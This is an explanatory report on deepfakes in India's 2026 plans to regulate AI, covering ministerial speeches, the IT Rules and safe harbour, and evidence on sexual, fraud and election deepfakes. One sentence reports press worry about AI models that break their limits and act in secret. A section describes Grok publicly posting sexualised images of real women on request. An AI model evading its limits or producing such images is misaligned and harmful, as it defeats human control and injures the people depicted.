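# Deepfakes in India's October 2026 plans to regulate AI

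## What did India's IT minister say about deepfakes in October 2026?

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a person or event falsely. Examples include a cloned voice that asks a relative for money and a video of a politician giving a speech that never took place. Since 20 February 2026, Indian rules have required online platforms to label realistic AI-made media and to remove unlawful items soon after a court or an authorised official tells them to. In October 2026 the government said it would consult the public on regulating AI more generally, and named deepfakes among its concerns.

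On 8 October, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Vaishnaw was speaking at the India launch of the *World Development Report 2026*, a World Bank study of AI in poorer countries. A consultation paper sets out ideas and asks for comments, and has no legal force. Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express article *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The minister also said that the technology industry would have to take "primary responsibility" for the risks of AI, including deepfakes.

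When the World Bank first released its study on 4 August, it argued in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. According to NDTV's *Why India Has Less To Fear From AI*, the bank wants countries to apply existing laws to AI's harms where necessary, protect privacy and prevent bias in automated decisions. Vaishnaw went further at the launch, arguing for a regulatory framework written for AI.

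The minister argued that deepfakes are improving fast, so people find it harder to tell them from genuine recordings and end up believing them. The New Indian Express quoted the minister as saying that some people get "lured into doing wrong things". This argument fits a fake endorsement of an investment scheme or a forged political speech well, but it fits sexual deepfakes less well. A fake nude of a real woman can harm her even when every viewer knows it is fake, and the remarks quoted in newspapers do not address that harm.

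Vaishnaw said that law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", the government's phrase for using technical tools and law together. Hindustan Times, in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), described the coming paper as the foundation of such a framework. The minister did not name the tools, but the obvious candidates for deepfakes are detection software and information embedded in a file that records how the file was made. The government already has detection projects under way in the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

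### Were deepfakes central to the plan?

IANS, an Indian news agency, opened its report by saying the paper had two key aims, ensuring AI safety and curbing the danger from deepfakes, and The New Indian Express put the same pair in its headline. In the quoted parts of the speech, though, Vaishnaw singled out only safety in the use of AI, calling it "the most important point". He mentioned everything else in lists, which covered cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, deepfakes, skilling (training people for changed work) and making sure that AI leaves no section of society behind.

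News reports of the same speech gave deepfakes different prominence. Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026), an edited report from the news agency PTI, put safety first and included deepfakes in a broader category, "AI harms, including deepfakes", alongside a human-first approach and skilling. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* gave deepfakes more weight, singling them out as a misuse that the consultation paper would examine. It also dwelt on the psychological effects of AI, which the minister had linked to certain disorders. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, listed the aims as safety and security, a human-first approach, skilling, inclusion and the restriction of harms, without naming deepfakes. The opening summary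 of Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) mentions only safety, skilling and inclusion.

Whether the headlines were fair depends largely on what Vaishnaw meant by safety. They were fair if "safety related to AI use" includes protecting people from AI-made fraud, because deepfakes then belong to the top item. If it means something narrower, such as keeping AI systems secure and under control, deepfakes come somewhere below. Vaishnaw listed safety and deepfakes separately among the problems that industry must deal with, which slightly favours the narrower reading. But he also listed "user harm" separately from deepfakes, even though deepfakes can plainly harm users. These were spoken lists with overlapping items, so their order is not good evidence of a ranking.

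Other evidence also suggests that deepfakes matter to Vaishnaw. In the quoted remarks, he explained them more fully than any other risk, including how they cause damage, and only mentioned cybersecurity. He was already pressing for stronger regulation of deepfakes on 17 February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'India in Talks With Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions'*. But he also called for a new legal framework for cybersecurity at the same summit, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). When officials began to talk openly about an AI law in the summer, Kumar (2026) named cyber threats and deepfakes together in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

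In early July, however, S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and the ministry's senior civil servant, said that existing law had so far been adequate for the first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes and AI-generated content, but that an additional law might now be needed (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026). By his account, existing law already deals with deepfakes to some extent, and the push for new legislation comes at least partly from other concerns. He did not say the deepfake problem was solved, and the minister's complaint three months later about their rising quality suggests that the ministry does not think it is.

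Deepfakes were one of the main concerns in Vaishnaw's speech of 8 October, and probably the one he described most vividly, but his words don't establish that they were the central concern. The speech also doesn't show how much of the later paper will deal with each subject, or how strict its proposals will be. Based on what Vaishnaw said, the paper could give deepfakes their own chapter or a paragraph under the heading of harms.

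### What happened to the promised paper

On 23 October, with the month from 8 October due to end on 8 November, Vaishnaw returned to the subject at the NDTV World Summit, a conference in New Delhi. The minister was firmer about the goal this time but less specific about the date. Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation, and that the paper would come in the "coming weeks", according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Hindustan Times, in *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026), reported Vaishnaw as saying that the risks had crossed a "threshold". The call for a law was a marked change from December 2025, when the government told Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage.

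Vaishnaw said that citizens, companies and other interested groups would be able to comment, but gave little detail about what the law would require. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors that are taking up AI quickly, without setting out draft duties for any of them. In the same speech, he said he wanted the countries with the world's leading AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

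The fuller accounts of this second speech, in EconoTimes and Andhrajyothy's Telugu report *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* ("A law to control AI?", 2026), do not mention deepfakes. Andhrajyothy reports the minister as saying that human safety must have the highest priority and that AI must always remain under human control. The newspaper itself linked those remarks to worldwide worry about AI models that break their limits and act in secret, which fits the minister's emphasis on human control.

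The lack of any mention of deepfakes may mean little. Both reports are short, the minister covered other topics at the event (Andhrajyothy reported a prediction about Indian-branded mobile phones), and neither report mentions Vaishnaw withdrawing anything from the 8 October list. Still, someone who followed only the second speech would have thought the planned law was about controlling AI systems in general, and would have had no reason to connect it with fake videos.

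The consultation paper did not appear in November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that it had been delayed amid global concerns over AI and encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). MeitY is Vaishnaw's ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. A day earlier, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet ("Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", December 2026). The timing suggests a connection, but it does not establish that this announcement delayed the paper.

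The ministry's reason for the delay concerns the most capable AI models, but a convincing fake voice or face does not require one. Officials may be adding material on advanced models while leaving the draft's section on deepfakes unchanged, or they may equally be rethinking the order of priorities. By 6 December MeitY had published no text that would show which, and there was no new date in Hindustan Times's headline or summary. The delay does not suspend anyone's duties under the February deepfake rules, because those rest on an existing law.

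### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

That law is the Information Technology Act, 2000, or IT Act, which is the basis for India's regulation of online platforms. An Act is a statute that both houses of Parliament have passed and the President has assented to. In June 2026 Vaishnaw argued that India needed a new law because the world of AI differs so much from the world of 2000, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*.

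Parliament often leaves the details of an Act to the government, and the responsible ministry fills them in by publishing rules in the official gazette. These rules are legally binding. The ministry must lay them before Parliament, which can change or cancel them, but they can take effect without a vote, so this method is quick. MeitY used this power to issue the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules, and the government has dealt with deepfakes by amending them. Rules rank below an Act and may not go beyond the one that authorises them, so a ministry cannot use them to create a new crime.

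A consultation paper comes well before either. MeitY can accept or ignore the comments it receives, and it can then amend the IT Rules again or draft a bill for Parliament. Free Press Journal reported that the government would seek views before going ahead with its plans, and that the responses would help to decide the responsibilities of technology companies. Even a finished draft would leave the timing open. Krishnan said in July that officials could prepare legislation but that a civil servant could not comment on when it would be released. Aryan reported that on 8 October Vaishnaw spoke of a paper that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", which could have meant more rules under the old Act. The minister's speech on 23 October made it clearer that he wanted a statute.

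The duties in the IT Rules apply to intermediaries, which are services that store or pass on other people's content. These include social networks such as Instagram and X, messaging apps, web hosts, search engines and telecom companies. Someone who makes and posts a deepfake is not acting as an intermediary, but ordinary law still applies to them, including fraud or defamation law where the facts fit.

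Safe harbour, a protection in section 79 of the IT Act, makes the rules effective. It shields an intermediary from liability for what its users post if the intermediary meets certain duties. Without such protection, a platform with hundreds of millions of users could face a lawsuit over any of their posts. An intermediary loses the protection for an item of unlawful content if it gains "actual knowledge" of the item and fails to act. Under Indian law, an intermediary has actual knowledge once it receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer. The rules deal separately with complaints from users.

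MeitY's amendment to the IT Rules, published on 10 February 2026, took effect ten days later. It requires intermediaries to label "synthetically generated information", the legal term for artificially made or altered audio or visual material that can be mistaken for a real person or event. They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or an authorised notice.

If a user uploads a fake video in which the head of a well-known bank recommends a fraudulent investment, the user can be prosecuted right away. The video site is not liable just for hosting the clip, as long as it has met its duties under the rules, including labelling. If a court then orders the site to remove the clip, the site must do so within three hours to keep its protection under section 79. A site that misses the deadline can no longer rely on that protection in a case about the video, but the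 bank's head or a defrauded customer would still have to show that the site broke some other law. The threat works because a large platform handles many such items and does not want to argue each of them in court.

It is unclear which companies Vaishnaw meant when he spoke of industry's "primary responsibility". Free Press Journal, which quoted him as saying that the "bulk of the responsibility" must lie with industry, took this to mean the businesses that develop and deploy AI systems. Safe harbour was designed for businesses that carry what other people say. A company that trains a video model and releases it for download may host no users' posts, so the threat of losing safe harbour would have little effect on it. A new Act could put duties on that company directly, or it could leave model makers alone and require more of platforms. Vaishnaw did not say in either speech which of these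 the government has in mind.

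## What harm do deepfakes do in India, and how well is it measured?

Vaishnaw argued that people believe deepfakes and then act on the false belief. He may have had politics in mind as well as fraud, since The New Indian Express reported that he also complained that deepfakes set "a totally wrong narrative". Police complaints from 2026 about fake investment advertisements support his argument well, but experiments on political deepfakes support it only partly. It is harder to establish how common any of these harms is in India, because the official crime figures have no category for deepfakes.

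### What the official figures count

Indians can report online crime through a government website, the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. It received 2,093 complaints about sexual content in 2019, 62,224 in 2022, 48,475 in 2024 and 25,408 in the first five months of 2025. These Home Ministry figures appear in *Cyber Crimes and Cyber Safety of Women* (2026), a report to Parliament by the Lok Sabha Committee on the Empowerment of Women.

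The ministry sorts these complaints into child sexual abuse material, content showing rape, sexually obscene material and sexually explicit acts. A fake nude of an adult could fall under either of the last two categories, along with real pictures that an ex-partner shared without permission. Complaints about obscene material rose by 54% between 2023 and 2024, while AI image tools were getting cheaper and better, but the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

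Police statistics are no more helpful. Police recorded 101,928 cybercrimes in 2024, of which 72.6% were banking or investment fraud and 3.1% were online sexual exploitation, according to IDR, an Indian publication on social development. Kashvi Verma, who wrote the IDR article, argues that the classification favours financial loss over damage to reputation, though fraud may also simply be more common. She also argues that the classification has no set category for deepfakes. The statistics hide some cases too, because they record only the most serious offence when a case involves several.

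Most complaints never reach those statistics. By December 2025 police had turned only 2.2% of the portal's 8.2 million complaints into first information reports, the documents that open a criminal investigation. Equality Now (2025), a women's rights organisation, found that police often refuse to file these reports or delay them. According to IDR, only 12.7% of women aged 15 and over are able to report a cybercrime online.

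Even with better record-keeping, deepfakes would be hard to count, because someone must first establish that a clip is AI-made. When a member of parliament in Singapore asked how many reports of deepfake impersonation the police had received in two years, the minister answered that they do not track this. Identifying AI-made content typically takes more detailed forensic work, according to *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. In India, the parliamentary committee found that most states lack adequate tools and staff for detecting deepfakes. PIB, the Indian government's press office, wrote in October 2025 that cases of deepfakes and phishing were "on the rise", but did not separate the two.

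### Sexual images made without consent

The best-documented Indian case is that of the Instagram account Babydoll Archi. According to police, an engineer from Assam, in India's north-east, began in 2018 or 2019 to put a former girlfriend's face on other women's bodies with a face-swapping app. He moved on to AI image generators and then to video as each became available. The account presented her as a former sex worker who had bought her freedom. The real woman was a homemaker in a small town and knew nothing about the account. Its following jumped from 82,000 to 1.4 million within days after a faked picture with an American adult film actress went viral. National news outlets printed the character's life story as fact.

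This account comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet Decode and the technology group Tattle that drew on court records and interviews with police. Police arrested the engineer in July 2025 and say he earned ₹1 million from subscriptions in the previous seven months. Nearly a year later, they had not completed the charge sheet, and he was out on bail. His father says someone framed him.

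People believed in Babydoll Archi, which fits the minister's argument. But the woman withdrew from public life after the arrest, when the media were widely reporting that the pictures were fake. By then pornographic websites had indexed her name, and exposing the fraud could not undo that.

The most useful Indian figure on the scale of the problem comes from a helpline for online abuse, where roughly 10% of reported cases involved AI-manipulated images, often used for blackmail or public shaming. The figure is from a report by Tattle and the Rati Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, as summarised in StopVAW's *India* (2025). It is based on actual cases, which makes it better than most, but it can't be extrapolated to the whole country because women who call a helpline are not a cross-section of Indian women, and many victims don't know that the images exist. The report also describes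 women who avoid being photographed or replace their profile pictures with drawings, and a count of victims would miss those who do this as a precaution.

Decode and Tattle also measured the supply side. One Telegram bot for making sexual images, whose interface can be switched to Hindi, had 43,604 monthly users. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how many women were targeted, because one user may target a dozen women and another may try the bot once on an invented face.

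Companies with a commercial interest in the problem make much larger claims. Pi-labs, an Indian firm that sells deepfake detection, reported that 93% of the victims of explicit deepfakes are women and that such content targeting women had grown by 900% "in recent years", according to MediaNews4U's *62% of deepfake abuse cases involving women go unreported due to stigma* (2026). The 93% figure is plausible given other sources, but the 900% figure means little without a starting number and dates. The firm also cited a rise in cybercrime complaints involving women from about 50,000 in 2024 to nearly 80,000 by 2026, but those complaints cover far more than deepfakes.

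### Grok and the notice to X

The largest known burst of sexualised AI images came from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok's public account to undress her or put her in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

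Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimated for The New York Times that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that 65% of the images, or just over three million, were sexualised images of women, men or children. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

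Much of the gap between 1.8 and three million comes from those definitions. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) supports the lower figure. Of more than 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, so about 43% of the images appeared to show women in minimal clothing. The estimate for children is less precise because the Center extrapolated from 101 sexualised images of children in its sample to a total of more than 23,000. Chance alone could make that total about a fifth too high or too low.

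None of these figures is a count of victims. One woman may appear in hundreds of images, and some images may show invented people or users who altered their own photographs. The estimates also leave out whatever people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Neither The Times nor the Center gave a figure for India.

MeitY acted early, writing to X's chief compliance officer for India on 2 January that people were misusing Grok to make and share obscene images of women, and that X was not following the IT Act and the IT Rules. It demanded a report on what X had done and warned of "strict legal consequences", according to News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). The ministry found X's first answer inadequate. X then accepted that it had made a mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to unnamed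 government officials quoted by Deccan Herald. There is no Indian total to compare those numbers with.

X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. By then, regulators in several countries were pressing X, so it is hard to say how much India contributed to the change.

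This episode had little to do with deception, because anyone who saw a picture on Grok's account could tell that a chatbot had made it. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" and "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself. Labelling the picture as AI-made would not have addressed her complaint.

### Fraud with borrowed faces and voices

The minister's argument applies almost exactly to investment fraud. In May 2026 police in Belagavi, in the southern state of Karnataka, said that a 76-year-old man had lost ₹790,000 to an online investment scheme promoted with a deepfake of the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman (ThePrint, 2026, *Deepfake video of Nirmala Sitharaman used to dupe Belagavi man*). Fraudsters had also used her face in earlier schemes, in which a 77-year-old retired engineer reportedly lost ₹9.2 million (Sharma, 2026, *Mumbai Cyber Fraud*) and a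 retired army captain reportedly lost ₹1.23 million (Sharma, 2026, *Fake AI Video Of Union FM Nirmala Sitharaman Dupes 82-Year-Old*).

Police registered these cases on the victims' complaints, and no court has yet tested them. It is also hard to separate the effect of the video from that of the promised returns. PIB Fact Check, the government's fact-checking unit, flagged one fake Sitharaman advertisement that offered up to ₹550,000 a week for an investment of ₹22,000, according to Outlook Money. An offer to multiply someone's money by 25 every week would sound absurd from a stranger, but the minister's face presumably makes some people take it seriously. All three victims were over 75, which may reflect whom the fraudsters target or just which victims newspapers choose to write about.

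The most repeated figure for this kind of fraud is that 47% of Indian adults have been the victim of an AI voice-cloning or deepfake scam or know someone who has, compared with 25% worldwide. *Deepfakes & financial cybercrime* (Kulkarni, 2026) attributes it to a 2025 analysis and adds that 83% of Indian victims of voice scams lost money. The same percentages appeared in May 2023 in *The Artificial Imposter*, a survey on voice cloning by McAfee, which sells anti-scam software. McAfee had polled about a thousand people in India. The 47% figure is therefore older than Kulkarni's attribution suggests. It also doesn't mean that nearly half of Indians have been victims, because it includes people who only know a victim, and several respondents may know the same one.

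A more basic problem with such surveys is that people can report only the fakes they noticed or learned about later. McAfee has also reported that 90% of Indians have been exposed to fake endorsements, a figure that NWMI, a network of women journalists, repeated as a sign of how pervasive deepfakes are. People who fell for an endorsement and never found out would have answered "no", while others may have mistaken a crudely edited advertisement, or even a genuine one, for a deepfake.

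There is no sound estimate of how many Indians lose money to deepfakes, or how much they lose. IDR's percentages imply about 74,000 police cases of banking and investment fraud in 2024, but they don't show how many involved a fake face or voice. The Home Ministry considers the threat to be growing. In June 2026, its cybercrime analysts warned of deepfake videos and synthetic identities aimed at financial and digital systems, according to Telangana Today's *MHA warns of rising AI-driven deepfake frauds targeting financial, digital systems* (2026). Fraudsters may therefore be trying to fool banks as well as savers.

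### Politicians and elections

In August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes and other AI-made posts about Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister. The posts falsely linked him and his family to impropriety in India's programme for blending ethanol into petrol, according to Nadkarni's column for the privacy association IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A month earlier, Nadkarni had reported a Delhi High Court order to take down five posts about Raghav Chadha, a member of Parliament.

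Court records like these are the firmest evidence of false statements about public figures, because a judge has looked at specific posts. But they are very incomplete, since they cover only people who can afford to sue and the posts their lawyers list. India has no national figure for how many such fakes circulate, and an order to remove a clip does not show that anyone believed it.

Election deepfakes have received more attention, but the evidence about them is just as thin. During the general election in April 2024, fake videos showed the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and supporting the opposition Congress party. Both actors said the clips were fake, and Reuters reported at the time that they had been viewed more than half a million times. India had nearly a billion eligible voters, and view counts don't show whether the clips changed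 any votes.

The best available figure on prevalence comes from *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024), which used messages collected from WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. About 1% of nearly 2,000 viral messages from 2023 contained AI-generated content. Because ordinary users had received these messages, the figure is more informative than a list of notorious cases. But it covers only one state and predates both the election campaign and cheap, convincing AI video, so it is a poor guide to the share in 2026.

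For later elections, the evidence is mainly the government's own account. ThePrint reported that MeitY told the Delhi High Court in a status report that deepfakes targeting women had increased during state elections, more so for certain well-known people. This suggests that the categories overlap, since a degrading fake of a woman in politics can be both sexual abuse and an attempt to influence voters. The ministry also told the court that deepfakes had "no fixed definition". The February 2026 amendment has since defined synthetically generated information for platforms, and that definition could also be used to count deepfakes.

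### Can people tell a deepfake from a real recording?

People cannot reliably tell deepfakes from real material, according to the largest review, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024). It combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants, who judged whether material was real or AI-made. Their average accuracy was 55.5%, and the margin of error included 50%, the score expected from guessing. Accuracy was somewhat higher for audio (62%) than for video (57%) or still images (53%), though these estimates were also uncertain. The review gives no separate result for Indian participants or Indian languages.

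Voice cloning, the technique behind fake calls from relatives, has improved since many of those experiments. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners pairs of English recordings. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, listeners thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real, they identified clones as AI-made only about 60% of the time. The study didn't test Hindi or Tamil, but it would be unwise to assume that people do better in those languages.

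iProov, a company that sells identity checks, reported a more alarming figure. In 2025 it tested 2,000 people in Britain and the United States and announced that only 0.1% could tell real from fake. That was the share who got every item right. Someone tossing a coin would get ten out of ten right about 0.1% of the time. The result is compatible with the academic finding that people are close to guessing, and doesn't show that they do worse.

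All this supports the minister's complaint that people can't distinguish deepfakes from genuine recordings. However, spotting a deepfake can be harder or easier in everyday life than in the laboratory. Participants know that some clips are fake and look for flaws, while a person scrolling on a phone usually doesn't. But someone who gets a strange call that seems to come from a relative can ring the relative back.

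### Do deepfakes change what people think?

The first step in Vaishnaw's argument is that people fail to spot fakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested the second step with 5,750 Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They placed invented scandals about a politician in a news feed, as a deepfake video for some participants and as audio or a text headline for others. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the text and audio convinced about as many. The video also didn't make people feel any worse about the politician than the text or audio did.

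This finding means that political deepfakes still often deceive people, about as often as older kinds of lie do. It weakens the case for treating deepfakes as uniquely persuasive, at least with the technology of 2020, when the researchers ran the experiments. They measured beliefs and feelings shortly after one exposure, not votes. The results may not apply to a campaign that floods a constituency with clips in the local language for weeks, which no one has tested experimentally in India.

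In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. If this holds more widely, even people who don't believe a deepfake may act on it, and India's main rule on deepfakes, a duty to label them, may not always prevent this.

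### Real recordings dismissed as fake

When people know that recordings can be forged, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". In an Indian example from April 2023, a politician in Tamil Nadu released audio clips in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then the state's finance minister, appeared to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Rajan said the clips were fabricated. The news site Rest of World had independent experts examine two of them. The experts disagreed about the first but concluded that the second was authentic, which Rajan continued to deny.

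*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured how well such denials work in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story false. The denial won back some support among participants who had read about the scandal, but had little effect among those who had watched a video. The data date from 2020 to 2022, when few people had seen a convincing deepfake, and people may trust video less now.

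The liar's dividend probably grows when nobody can check a recording quickly. The Lok Sabha Committee on the Empowerment of Women found that most states lack the necessary forensic tools and staff, so police in much of India can't check recordings quickly. A woman with a genuine recording of a threat, or a journalist with a genuine recording of a minister, may then be told that AI made it.

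## How did the government come to plan a new AI law?

In April 2023, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Over the next three years, the government dealt with AI through advisories, guidelines and amendments to existing rules, and deepfakes prompted several of these steps. Vaishnaw reversed his position in 2026, when he called for an AI law.

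### 2023 and 2024: advisories instead of a law

The government's position was already inconsistent in 2023. Around the time of the April statement, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed successor to the IT Act. The blueprint mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, describes the government as swinging between leaving AI alone and intervening directly. The Digital India Act never reached Parliament, and by December 2025 it had stalled (Singh, 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*).

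Deepfakes became urgent for the ministry in November 2023, after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread widely. On 7 November MeitY sent social media companies an advisory, which is a letter telling companies how a ministry expects them to follow existing law. It reminded them to remove such material within 36 hours of a report. A second advisory, on 26 December, told platforms to explain clearly to users what the IT Rules prohibit. Advisories don't create new legal duties, but a platform that ignores one risks a dispute over its safe harbour.

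The ministry went much further in an advisory in March 2024. It told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, and to take steps against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. The permission requirement surprised the industry and drew sharp criticism. The ministry withdrew the advisory and issued a new one.

One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This is a single anonymous account, and the official may have wanted to distance the ministry from an embarrassment. But other evidence in the study points to disagreement within the government. MeitY favoured a "light touch", while an official who worked on AI policy complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks.

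There was little demand for a general AI law at the time. Mohanty and Sahu found no support for one among the industry representatives they spoke to, and most of the activists and academics agreed that India should not adopt one yet. The study recommended regulating specific problems, such as deepfakes.

In December 2024 Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government was planning an AI law and, if not, why not. In his written reply, in the Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw did not answer either question directly. He listed deepfakes among the challenges of AI and pointed to the IT Rules, under which platforms already had to remove deepfakes or lose safe harbour. He also mentioned a government committee on deepfakes and an advisory group working on a regulatory framework for AI.

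Five days later he told the lower house that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that it would need a "lot of consensus", according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). The government had therefore softened its flat refusal of 2023 a year and a half before the minister called for a law.

### Late 2025: no new law "at this stage"

In October 2025 MeitY published draft rules on labelling synthetic media, which became the February 2026 amendment. On 5 November 2025, two weeks after publication of the draft, the government released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a set of principles and recommendations with no legal force. Some news reports give the wrong year for the guidelines. IANS, for example, reported in October 2026 that the government had released them "earlier this year".

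A committee appointed by MeitY wrote the Guidelines. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. It preferred to have each sector's regulator govern how AI is used rather than regulate the technology itself. One of its seven principles was "Innovation over Restraint", which meant that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal.

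The committee used deepfakes as an example of a problem that existing law could address, writing that the IT Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, could be used against people who impersonate others with them. But a few pages later it called harmful deepfakes a "growing menace to society" and said that "immediate action is required". It recommended that experts develop standards for tracing where content came from. It also wanted a new governance group to review the rules in this area and propose "additional legal measures if necessary".

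These two passages are compatible, because a law can make impersonation illegal without helping anyone identify a fake or find its maker, and the committee's proposals mostly addressed that practical problem. But well before Vaishnaw's speech in October 2026, the government's advisers were describing deepfakes both as a problem that existing law covered and as an emergency.

The Guidelines also left room for later legislation. The committee said that the IT Act needed amending because its categories did not fit AI well. Safe harbour does not protect a service that modifies the content it passes on, so the committee doubted that it would cover many systems that generate content themselves. For the long term, the committee's action plan included drafting new laws as risks and capabilities emerged.

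On 16 December, Krishnan, the IT secretary, repeated the case against a new law, telling a business audience that India already had many laws and that he was personally inclined to avoid another "unless you absolutely have to". He said the government did not want to hinder innovation but would step in if AI caused harm, according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

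Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, one that applies across all sectors, at this stage. His statement, in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), described India's approach as a combination of legal safeguards and technology, such as government-funded research on deepfake detection.

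The government has set aside little money for that side of the approach. The "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, which supports deepfake detection projects, has a budget of about ₹205 million over five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's ₹103.7 billion, according to figures MeitY gave Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology for its report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

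### The bodies that would shape a law

In April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), the main body that the Guidelines had recommended. It coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators. Vaishnaw chairs it and Prasada is vice-chair. The other members include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, the head of its policy think tank NITI Aayog, four senior civil servants and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

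Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* (2026) lists the group's terms of reference. The group is to study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need for legal amendments, which makes it an obvious place to decide what an AI law should cover. It can also issue guidelines to hold companies to Indian law. But much of its work is economic, such as forecasting how AI will affect jobs and sorting uses of AI into those that India should deploy, pilot or defer.

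The terms of reference don't mention deepfakes, although the Guidelines had called for the new group to review the rules on them. The group's members, who will discuss what a law should contain, include no one from the Home Ministry, which runs the national cybercrime portal, or from the ministry for women and children. The group can consult either ministry, though.

A second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), advises the group. Krishnan chairs it as MeitY's secretary. According to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026), its members are B. Ravindran of IIT Madras, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of three industry bodies: Nasscom for software companies, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware manufacturers. The committee briefs the group on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps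 and other countries' rules. Technology companies therefore have a formal channel into the work through their associations, but organisations that help deepfake victims do not.

News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes the expert committee as an advisory body and leaves strategy and coordination to the group. The AI Safety Institute, which is older than both, tests AI systems and helps draft technical standards. None of the three can pass a law. On 8 October Vaishnaw said he would ask "the department" for the consultation paper, which presumably means MeitY's officials are writing it, possibly with the group's help.

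### The change of position

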